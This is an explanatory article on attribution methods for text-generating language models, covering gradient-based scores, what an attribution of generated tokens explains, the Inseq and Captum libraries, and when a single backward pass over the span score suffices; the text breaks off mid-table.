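# Iterative attribution methods for sequence-to-sequence models and their cost

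## How text is generated and how inputs are scored

Input attribution methods score each part of a machine learning model's input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. If a classifier labels a film review "positive", an attribution method gives each word of the review a number, and a large number means the label depended heavily on that word. Researchers use these scores to check what a model relies on. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) measured how much a Turkish-to-English translation model relied on the occupation named in a sentence when choosing "he" or "she" for a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun.

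A sequence-to-sequence model, such as a translation model, takes one text and produces another. Chatbots and summarisers do much the same. These models are harder to explain than classifiers because they make a separate prediction for each token they generate and use their earlier output as input. Attribution methods for them therefore tend to repeat some computation, often many times.

### Tokens and the two kinds of model

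A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a tokenizer splits "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation". The first layer of the model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the rest of the model does arithmetic on those numbers. Nearly all current text generators are transformers. These networks are built around an operation called attention, which lets the computation at one token's position use a weighted mix of information from other positions.

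Transformers that generate text have either an encoder-decoder or a decoder-only layout. An encoder-decoder model uses an encoder for the input text and a decoder for the output. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, distinguish three kinds of attention in this layout: input tokens attend to one another, output tokens attend to one another, and output tokens attend to input tokens through a cross-attention module. A decoder-only model puts the prompt and the response into a single sequence and uses one attention module for all three.

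In either layout, the decoder must not use tokens that come later in the text. A look-ahead mask prevents this by setting the attention scores of future tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). An encoder has no such mask, so each source word can also draw on the words to its right.

The layout matters for attribution mostly for practical reasons. An encoder-decoder model takes the source text and the response tokens as separate inputs, so a user can easily score one without the other. Inseq, a software library by Sarti and colleagues, has a setting for this. In a decoder-only model, the prompt and the response so far form a single sequence, and a method usually returns scores for both together.

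Decoder-only models now dominate. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute this mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any lack of capability in encoder-decoder models. Translation systems still use both designs. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoder-only and an encoder-decoder version of a system that covers more than 1,600 languages.

### Writing one token at a time, scoring all at once

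Take the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir", and treat each word as one token. At the first step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one, here "Le". The model then runs again with "Le" as part of its input and produces "chien". This goes on until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

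$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the source text in an encoder-decoder model), $y_t$ is the response token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, meaning the response tokens before $y_t$. The prefix counts as input because predictions can depend on it too. For example, "noir" is masculine to agree with "chien", so its prediction can depend on both "black" in the source and "chien" in the prefix.

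If the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is 0.324 (ignoring the end marker). Adding logarithms is more convenient than multiplying probabilities, so the span score of the response is the sum of the four natural logarithms, about −1.13. This gives an attribution method the single number it needs as its target. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the span score when the user specifies a target text, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) bases its attributions on the same quantity.

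Generation takes one forward pass (one run through the network from input to output) per token, and the passes must happen in order because each needs the token the last one produced. Scoring a finished response takes only one pass, because all its tokens are known and the look-ahead mask ensures that the computation at each position uses only what came before. For example, if the network is given the source and the whole of "Le chien est noir", one pass gives the probability it assigned to each of the four tokens. Models are also trained this way, which is called teacher forcing. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) draws the same contrast between known tokens, which a model can score in parallel, and new ones, which each need their own pass.

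Scoring a text instead of generating it saves more waiting time than arithmetic. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the total number of operations from the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Systems that generate text store intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at each step, so by the paper's formulas, generating and scoring take roughly the same number of operations per token. Generating has a much longer chain, because a 1,000-token response takes about 1,000 consecutive passes to write and only one to score.

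A single pass gives probabilities only for the text that is fed in. If someone changes "black" to "white" in the source, one pass will show how far the probability of "noir" falls. Measuring the probability of the original response under a changed prompt is called rescoring. To find out whether the model would now write "blanc", one has to let it generate again.

### The gradient as a score

Miglani and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, one per feature. The simplest choice is the gradient, which measures how fast the output score changes when each feature changes slightly. They describe this as a first-order approximation, meaning that close to the input, the model behaves like a weighted sum of its features, with the gradients as weights.

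A made-up sentiment classifier with two inputs shows how this works. Let $x_1$ be the strength of the word "very" in a review and $x_2$ the strength of the word "good", and let the score for "positive" be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + x_1 x_2$$

so that "good" counts by itself and "very" only amplifies it. For a review with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ the score is 6. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is 3. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $1 + x_1$, which is 2.

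| Word | Input value | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| good | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The gradient alone ranks "very" first, because a small change in it moves the score the most. Multiplying each gradient by the input value reverses the order, because the review contains three times as much "good" as "very". Both rankings are valid, since the gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient times input estimates how much of the score is due to the feature being present. However, the two products add up to 9, while the classifier's score is only 6, because gradient times input counts the term $x_1 x_2$, which depends on both words, in full for each of them.

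In a language model the inputs are embeddings. A token is an entry in a list, and one can't nudge a list entry by a small amount, so methods take the gradient at the embedding instead. That produces one derivative for each number in the embedding, 4,096 of them per token in the largest models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Something has to merge these into one score. With gradient times input, each derivative is multiplied by the matching number in the embedding and the products are summed:

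$$s_i = \left\langle e_i, \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rangle$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ is the target score. *ABLE* (2026) applies exactly this formula with a summed log-probability as $F$. The alternative is to take the length of the gradient vector, as Sarti and colleagues did in their pronoun study, but a length is never negative, so one can no longer tell whether a token pushed the score up or down. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tried a vector length in preliminary experiments, found that it did much worse, and settled on gradient times input for merging.

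Three terms recur whenever people compare such methods.

A baseline is a neutral input, such as zero embeddings or mask tokens, that a method compares with the real input. Choosing one is difficult for models that generate text token by token because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, they were never trained to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information.

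An attribution method satisfies completeness if its attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's score on the real input and its score on the baseline. In the sentiment example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the attribution scores would have to sum to 6, but those from gradient times input summed to 9.

Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model's computation depends on, rather than how plausible they look to a reader. Ding and Koehn note that "decision mechanism" has no standard definition, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they check that scores stay stable under changes that should not affect the decision mechanism, or they delete the top-scoring tokens.

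### What one backward pass gives, and what it costs

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works from the output towards the input. Single-pass saliency refers to scores that need one pass of each kind, usually the gradient or the gradient times the input.

One backward pass computes the derivatives of a target score with respect to every input token's embedding, however long the text. Most of a network's computation is multiplying a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get $y = Wx$. If the derivatives of the target score with respect to every entry of $y$ are known, the chain rule gives the derivatives for every entry of $x$ in a single multiplication by the transposed matrix, $W^{\mathsf{T}}$. The backward pass starts from the target score and repeats this step layer by layer until it has a derivative for every number in every token's embedding. Working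 forward from the inputs would take a separate pass for each of those numbers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this method to get influence scores for all input positions from one backward pass.

One backward pass gives the gradient of one target score with respect to all the inputs. Explaining "Le", "chien", "est" and "noir" separately therefore usually takes four backward passes.

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this ratio to estimate training compute, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI computing, found backward-to-forward ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 as the typical case. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article about more efficient fine-tuning, counts the operations behind this ratio. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, the forward pass takes $N^2$ multiply-and-add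 operations. The backward pass takes $N^2$ each for the gradients with respect to the layer's input and the weights.

But attribution doesn't need the weight gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. If the software skips them, the backward pass through these layers takes about as much compute as one forward pass instead of two. Attention is an exception because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so gradients are needed for both. *CWM* (2025) puts the backward compute for those multiplications at twice the forward compute, and none of it is for weight gradients. This hardly matters for short texts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it examined, which would make an input-only backward pass equivalent to around 1.1 forward passes. For very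 long prompts, the figure rises towards two.

Two forward passes is therefore a cautious estimate of the compute for a backward pass. Single-pass saliency takes about as much compute as three forward passes in total, or a little over two if the software skips the weight gradients. A backward pass also requires more memory, because it reuses each layer's results, which a forward pass alone can discard once the next layer has used them. Besta and colleagues estimate that the memory for intermediate results per token grows with the number of layers only if a backward pass follows.

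### Three things to repeat

As *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) observes, each step of generation is a classification in which the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. The input grows by one token per step. Any attribution method for classifiers will therefore work on a single step. Attributing generated text takes a lot of computation because of repetition, and a method may repeat over three things.

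- **Response tokens.** The method runs once for "Le", once for "chien" and so on, each time with the prefix as it then stood, and so gives every word of the response its own explanation.
- **Altered inputs.** The method runs the model on many changed versions of the same input, for instance with words removed or, in integrated gradients, at points between a baseline and the real input, because a single gradient only describes what happens very close to the input as it is.
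- **Hops.** The method first finds which earlier response tokens an answer depended on, then makes those tokens the next target, and continues until the influence leads back to the prompt.

If a method computes gradients on several altered inputs for each output word, the total number of gradient computations is the number of words times the number of altered inputs. Explaining a four-word French sentence with 20 altered inputs per word takes 80 gradient computations, while the model generated the sentence in four steps.

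## What an attribution of generated text explains

For a review classifier, the question "which input caused this output?" is clear because the review is the input and the label is the output. But when a translation model writes "Le chien est noir", it uses its own earlier outputs "Le", "chien" and "est" as inputs to predict "noir". Anyone attributing "noir" therefore has to decide whether those three words can count as causes. That decision changes the scores and affects how much computation a method has to repeat.

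### Three questions about one translation

Suppose a user wants to know why a model translating "The dog is black" ended its French sentence with "noir".

The broadest version of the question is which words in the source and the prefix helped the model predict "noir". "Black" and "chien" should both score highly, and perhaps "est" as well, because an adjective is likely to follow it.

A narrower version holds the prefix fixed. The model still takes "Le chien est" as input, but only the source words receive scores. The scores then show which source words account for "noir" given that prefix, and the answer should be mainly "black".

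The user may instead want to explain the whole sentence. The target is then the span score, and again only the source words receive scores. The score for "dog" includes its effect on "chien", and the score for "black" includes its effect on "noir". Since the span score is a sum of log-probabilities, the gradient-based score for "black" is the sum of its scores for the four French words. The sum doesn't show which French word "black" affected, and if "black" made one of them more likely and another less likely, the two effects partly cancel.

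Holding the prefix fixed removes the prefix's scores, but it can also change the scores of the source words. Take a made-up score for "noir":

$$F = 2b + c + d - cd$$

Here $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1 if "black", "chien" and "dog", respectively, are present and 0 if they are absent. "Black" adds two points to the score. Evidence that the noun is masculine adds one point, whether it comes directly from "chien" or is inferred from "dog", so having both words adds no more than having one. The score is 3 with all three words and 0 with none.

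If all three words can receive scores, a method has 3 points to distribute, and a natural choice is to split the shared point equally between "chien" and "dog". If "chien" stays fixed, the score without any source words is already 1, so only 2 points are left to distribute, and "dog" gets none of them.

| Word | Prefix can receive scores | Prefix held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| black | 2 | 2 |
| dog | 0.5 | 0 |
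| chien | 0.5 | no score |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

Single-pass saliency can't show this difference because it takes the gradient at the real input in both cases. Holding the prefix fixed only removes the prefix's scores and leaves the source words' scores unchanged.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question. The paper is a single-author preprint from Guide Labs, a company that works on interpretable language models. It proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" of five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

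- the score, which is the number the method attributes, such as a probability or a log-probability
- the conditioning, which is whatever the method holds fixed
- the output to explain
- the process by which the model generates text
- the eligible features, which are the parts of the input that can receive attribution.

Here, a token that is "held fixed" stays in the forward pass at its real value, and the method neither removes it nor moves it towards a baseline.

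| Element | "noir", by source and prefix | "noir", by source, prefix fixed | Whole sentence, by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | span score |
| Conditioning | nothing fixed | "Le chien est" fixed | "Le chien est noir" fixed |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right |
| Eligible features | source and prefix | source | source |

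The process is the same in all three columns because the model always writes from left to right. It differs for diffusion language models, which refine a whole sequence over many steps. For those models, one can ask which step fixed the answer as "Paris" instead of another capital.

Nguyen's contract leaves the choice of question to the application. It is most useful for comparing tools. Nguyen classes Inseq as a tool that usually explains the next token by everything before it, while *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method that explains a whole response by the sources in the prompt. The two can therefore rank parts of the same prompt differently without either being wrong.

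### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen calls the main mistake the self-attribution fallacy, which is treating attribution to the model's own generated tokens as if it were evidence about the prompt. In the example, a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in it. A developer runs an attribution method on the invented token, with the document and the summary so far as input. Most of the attribution goes to the words just before the invented token and little goes to the document, so the developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

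When a model invents a token in a summary, attribution scores show which words helped to predict it at that step, but not which passage of the document accounts for it. To find that passage, a developer would have to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document. The first analysis points to repairs in how the model continues its own text, and the second to repairs involving a passage in the source.

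Holding the prefix fixed can hide indirect influence, though, as an example from Sarti and colleagues shows. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", turning "her" into "zijn" (his). For "zijn", the source word "teacher" received a score of only 0.03, while "leraar" (male teacher) in the prefix received 0.13. The model plausibly chose a masculine noun for "teacher" first and then matched the pronoun to it. An analysis that holds "leraar" fixed would miss this influence of "teacher" on "zijn". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* makes this objection to methods that score only the prompt, and proposes tracing influence back through the generated tokens.

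If a method scores only the prompt and rescales the scores to add up to 100%, the prompt will appear to explain everything, even where it barely mattered. The unscaled total avoids this because it gives the prompt's contribution with the prefix in place. In the made-up example, that contribution was 2 of the 3 points.

Sometimes researchers want to know the prefix's share. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much translation models relied on the source and how much on their own earlier output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Models trained on more data tended to rely more on the source.

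"Self-attribution" also has an unrelated meaning in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), where it refers to a model's written statement about which information influenced its answer.

### How much the choice changes the scores

Nguyen tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen attributed the answers with integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline (here, zero embeddings) and the real input. With every earlier token eligible, the attribution, ignoring signs, divided as follows:

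| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Chat-template tokens mark where the text and each speaker's turn begin. Much of their share went to the marker at the start of the text, which tends to receive a lot of attention in language models even though it carries no content. Excluding the template tokens, the prefix has about 45% of the remaining attribution and the question about 39%. The prefix doesn't dominate here as it does in the summary example, but a reader who thought these scores explained the output by the prompt alone would still be badly misled.

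When Nguyen then held the prefix fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, a little over half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

The choice of score mattered about as much. A model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Nguyen attributed the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. The correlation between rankings was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

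The gradients explain why. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $p_v$ its probability and $y$ the token to explain, then

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

The logit of "noir" rises with anything that supports "noir", even if it supports "noire" and "blanc" just as much. The log-probability subtracts the support for other tokens. The probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_y$, which is the same for every prompt token at any one input. Log-probability and probability therefore give the same ranking with single-pass saliency. Their rankings differ with integrated gradients because $p_y$ changes between the baseline and the real input, so the two scores weight the gradients along that path differently. The lowest of Nguyen's three correlations is therefore specific to methods that combine several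 gradients.

These results cover one attribution method, and the correlations come from one model. Integrated gradients is also numerically unreliable on mixture-of-experts models, as Nguyen's own routing experiment shows, so some of the reordering may be calculation error. The correlations are therefore rough, but the made-up score for "noir" shows that holding the prefix fixed can change the source words' scores even when the arithmetic is exact.

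The short answers are a further limit, because the prefix grows as the model writes. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured how attribution was split between prompt and response in somewhat longer answers from another model, Qwen3-4B. They attributed each generated token to features inside the network and recorded whether each feature sat at a prompt token or a response token. The prompt had the larger share at first, but the response's share equalled it at around token 25 and reached about 55% by token 30. The check was small, with five sampled answers for each of 40 contexts, and its percentages aren't directly comparable with Nguyen's. Still, it suggests that 29% would be too low for a response of several hundred tokens.

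Cho and colleagues also compared the prompt features behind different tokens of the same answer. Neighbouring tokens depended on similar features, but for tokens more than about ten apart, the overlap was no greater than with a random other answer to the same prompt. Explaining one token is therefore a poor substitute for explaining a long response.

### Why this token and not that one

The formula for the log-probability can also be written as

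$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_v p_v \left( \nabla z_y - \nabla z_v \right)$$

In this form, the log-probability compares "noir" with every token in the vocabulary and gives likely alternatives more weight. A contrastive target compares "noir" with a single alternative by attributing the difference between two logits, $z_{\text{noir}} - z_{\text{blanc}}$. This difference is a single number, so it still takes only one backward pass.

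The choice of alternative determines which decision behind the word the attribution explains. The attribution should highlight "black" when the alternative to "noir" is "blanc" (white), and "chien" when the alternative is the feminine "noire".

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced such targets for language models. In one example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking". When the alternative is "crying", "dog" stands out, and when the alternative is "walking", "stop" does.

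Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They scored each method on how highly it ranked this word, with 1 meaning that it always came first. For this kind of sentence, the contrastive target raised the score of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.50 to 0.86. For sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the determining word comes directly before the target, it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51. Ordinary gradient times input scores well on these sentences because it already favours the preceding token. Contrastive targets did better on average, and for most methods the advantage grew with the distance between the determining word and the target.

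They also asked only ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% without an explanation to 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

In translation, a contrastive target can show that a word choice is explained by the prefix, the words the model has already generated. A model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener", and its next word was the formal "votre" (your). The ordinary explanation highlighted only English words, which can't explain the formality because English "your" doesn't mark it. When "votre" was contrasted with the informal "ton", the explanation also highlighted the formal French words "Vous" and "pouvez".

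Contrastive targets need a suitable alternative, which long responses often lack. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path. They found a clean pair in about a fifth of cases overall, ranging from 17% to 41% depending on the test. Their criteria were strict, and they excluded some failures because a small model couldn't recover even when given the right token. Among the clean cases, the attributions were informative for some failures but not others.

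### Rescoring the response or generating a new one

Many methods, and most tests of faithfulness, change the prompt and measure the effect on the output. They can rescore the original response or generate a new one with the model.

Rescoring shows how strongly a part of the prompt supported the response the model actually gave. ContextCite's evaluation rescores the original response after removing the highest-scoring sources and measures how far its log-probability falls. Suppose that removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other three words unchanged. The span score then falls from −1.13 to −3.32, so "black" contributed about 2.2 to the score.

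Generating a new response to an altered prompt shows what the model would have written instead. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes one such method, which alters words in the prompt, generates an output for each version and measures how much it differs from the original output. This is the right approach if the user wants to know whether a different prompt would have changed the answer. It is also the only option when a model's interface returns text without probabilities.

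A change to the prompt can affect the probability of the original response and the content of a new one by very different amounts. It might lead the model to prefer another phrasing, making the original wording much less likely even though a new response would say the same thing. Conversely, suppose the model always picks the most likely token and begins with "Le" at a probability of 0.50, ahead of "Un" at 0.47. If a change to the prompt shifts these to 0.48 and 0.49, the log-probability of "Le" falls by only 0.04, but the new response starts with "Un" and may continue quite differently.

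*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on summaries of news articles. It ranked parts of each article by their effect on the log-probability of the original summary, and then by their effect on the similarity between that summary and a newly generated one. The log-probability rankings clearly differed from the similarity rankings but still did well when judged by text similarity, so the paper recommends log-probability wherever it is available. However, in a survey of 88 practitioners, more people thought that a ranking based on text similarity explained the summary better. The paper acknowledges that the survey measured how faithful the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were.

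According to Nguyen, a faithfulness test should match the question the attribution is meant to answer. If an attribution explains a given response by its prompt, the test should change only the prompt and rescore that same response, because generating a new response would address a different question.

New responses bring a further complication when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two responses to the same prompt will then differ anyway, so a difference after a change to the prompt may be due to chance. One can average over many samples, or reuse the same random numbers for both prompts, as in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). That method draws a random number $g_v$ for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total:

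$$y = \arg\max_v \left( \log p_v + g_v \right)$$

With the same random numbers $g_v$ under the changed prompt, another token can replace the original at a given step only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. If the random numbers behind an existing response are unknown, the procedure in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can sample values consistent with that response and use them to generate the alternative response.

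## Attributing each generated token in turn

Most tools explain a response one token at a time and collect the results in a table.

### The procedure and its table

1. Fix the response, either by letting the model generate it or by supplying a text.
2. Pick a response token, starting with the first, and give the model the prompt and the prefix.
3. Take that token's score, usually its log-probability.
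4. Attribute the score to all earlier tokens, which gives one number for each.
5. Store the numbers as a row, add the token to the prefix and move on to the next one.

For "Le chien est noir", the input at the start is just the four source words, so "Le" gets a row of four scores. By "noir", the prefix has three words, so the row has seven scores. The table below shows what the result might look like. The row for "noir" uses the made-up score from earlier, with the prefix able to receive scores, and the other rows are invented to match.

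| | The | dog | is | black | Le | chien | est |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Le** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **chien** | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | | |
| **est** | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| **noir** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Some cells are empty because a token can't depend on itself or on a later token. A prompt of $n$ tokens and a response of $m$ tokens give $nm + m(m-1)/2$ scores, which is 22 here.

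Each row shows how much each input mattered for one word of the response, and each column shows how much one input mattered for each word. "Dog" matters most for "chien" but also for "Le", because the article has to match the noun's gender.

A table can also show how influence shifts during a response. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The share of attribution on "innovate" falls from 0.7 for "think" to 0.15 for "box", as the earlier words of the idiom receive more of it, while the probability of each new word rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A single set of scores for the whole phrase would hide this shift.

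### Inseq and Captum

Two open-source libraries automate the procedure. Captum, from Meta, is a general collection of attribution methods. Inseq takes many of its methods from Captum and adapts them to text generation.

According to Sarti and colleagues, Inseq generates the whole response, then attributes it step by step. Users can also supply a response, such as a correct translation that the model failed to produce, though the results are less reliable if the text is very unlike what the model would write. Inseq can also record other quantities at each step, such as the token's probability. Users can set a start and end position to analyze only part of the response, which saves time if they are interested in only one pronoun.

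For encoder-decoder models, Inseq keeps source scores and prefix scores in separate tables and computes the prefix scores only on request. Sarti and colleagues recommend including them in most cases. When a model answers "yes" to "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", for instance, whether it stops there depends on the "yes" it has just generated. In their Dutch translation, "De leraar verliest zijn baan", the prefix scores add up to 0.23 for the second word and 0.41 for the last. Source scores alone are useful for aligning words between two languages, such as by matching each French word to the English word with the highest score in its row.

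Captum's gradient-based tool runs the same loop but keeps only the scores on the prompt. According to Captum's source code, the tool appends the prefix to the prompt for each response token, attributes the token's log-probability and then discards the scores on the prefix. In Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a prompt of 18 tokens and a response of 15 give a table with 15 rows, one per response token, and 18 columns, one per prompt token, plus a list of 18 scores for the response as a whole.

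The two libraries also differ in their default settings. According to its documentation, Inseq attributes the probability of each token, not the log-probability. For gradient methods, it then reduces each token's gradient vector to its length and rescales the scores so that they sum to one for each generated token.

| | Inseq, default for gradients | Captum, gradient-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Score | probability | log-probability |
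| Prefix scores | kept for decoder-only models, optional for encoder-decoder models | discarded |
| Merging the numbers within an embedding | vector length, so no signs | sum, so signs remain |
| Rescaling | scores for each generated token sum to 1 | none |

These settings make a direct comparison of the two libraries' scores misleading, even for the same model and response. Inseq also displays each generated token as a column, while Captum displays it as a row.

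### Merging tokens into words

When a word spans several tokens, people rarely care about the tokens separately. Inseq lets users merge columns for a split word in the input and rows for one in the response. Summing is the natural choice for rows of log-probability scores, because a word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the summed rows are an attribution of the whole word. If each row has already been rescaled to total one, summing two rows gives a total of two, which makes a two-token word look twice as dependent on its input as a one-token word. Averaging the rows avoids this.

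If the method uses vector lengths, the result depends on whether the pieces of a word are added before or after taking lengths. Suppose the two pieces of an input word have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). Adding the vectors first gives (3, 4), which has length 5, while taking the lengths first gives 3 + 4 = 7. With gradient times input, the order makes no difference because both steps are sums. Sarti and colleagues avoided the problem in their Turkish study by using only the first token's score for occupations that spanned several tokens.

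Methods that remove parts of the input need related tokens to be grouped beforehand. In Captum's tutorial, the tokenizer splits "Palm" in the city name "Palm Coast" into "Pal" and "m". Removing one piece leaves a place name that doesn't exist, so the change in the model's output is hard to interpret. Captum therefore lets users define "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with another city.

### When one run is enough

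The procedure runs an attribution method once per response token. If the user only wants one score per prompt token for the whole response, a single run will often do, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_i} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \frac{\partial}{\partial e_i} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side is the gradient of the span score, which takes one backward pass. The right side is the sum of the $m$ gradients that the token-by-token procedure computes. The two sides agree, apart from small numerical differences, because one forward pass over the finished response gives the same log-probabilities as $m$ separate steps. Multiplying both sides by the embedding $e_i$ gives the same result for gradient times input.

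The argument extends to every method $A$ that is linear in the score, meaning that $A(F + G) = A(F) + A(G)$ for any two scores $F$ and $G$. Integrated gradients qualifies. So do Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and for which Miglani and colleagues list linearity among the known properties. If a linear method produced the table for "Le chien est noir", one run on the span score would give the column totals directly:

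| The | dog | is | black | Le | chien | est |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The totals for the prefix columns are also correct. The total for "chien" is its effect on "est" and "noir", the only words that came after it.

Some published work runs attribution once per generated token when a single run would be enough. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, as needing one backward pass per target token. That is true if each token needs its own row. But AttnLRP divides relevance in proportions that depend on the forward pass and not on the target, so a backward pass that starts from all the target tokens at once returns the sum of their rows. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) runs AttnLRP at every generation step, discards the scores on generated tokens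 and averages the rest. An average is a sum divided by the number of steps, so one backward pass could replace the loop for these basic scores. *Integrated Gradients and Text Generation*, a PyTorch forum thread, suggests the same loop and averaging, and a single run on the span score would give the same result there too.

Captum's gradient-based tool also computes every row and adds them up. According to a comment in its code, the sum is the attribution of the whole sequence. The loop is justified because the tool also returns the table. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) skips the table and attributes the summed log-probability of the response in one backward pass.

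The totals match only if both calculations use the same baseline and hold the same tokens fixed. In the table above, the prefix could receive scores, and "dog" got 0.5 for "noir". If the run on the span score instead holds the prefix fixed, "dog" gets nothing for "noir", as in the earlier example, so its total no longer matches the sum of its column.

For the token gradients to add up to the gradient of the span score, each token must also be scored by its log-probability. Inseq's default score is the probability, whose gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the probability. With the probabilities used earlier for "Le chien est noir", adding up the raw gradients would give "Le" a weight of 0.5 and "noir" a weight of 0.9. One backward pass can also compute that sum, but it is the gradient of the sum of the four probabilities, not of the span score.

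Linearity also allows other weights. A user interested only in nouns and adjectives can give every other word a weight of zero and still use a single pass, provided the weights are known in advance. This suits interactive tools such as Sequence Salience, which Tenney, Mullins and colleagues built at Google (*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, 2024). Its users select the part of the response they want to explain, and with a linear method each selection needs only one run, however many tokens it contains.

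Someone who wants to compare many selections may still prefer to compute the table once and add up rows as needed. Word alignment requires the separate rows, and so do some methods for tracing influence through the model's earlier output.

### When the scores have different signs

A single run on the span score also won't do if the user wants to take absolute values, take vector lengths or rescale each row before adding. These operations aren't linear, and they can change which input comes out on top. Suppose a response has two tokens and the prompt has two inputs, a and b:

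| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **Token 1** | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| **Token 2** | −1.0 | +0.4 |

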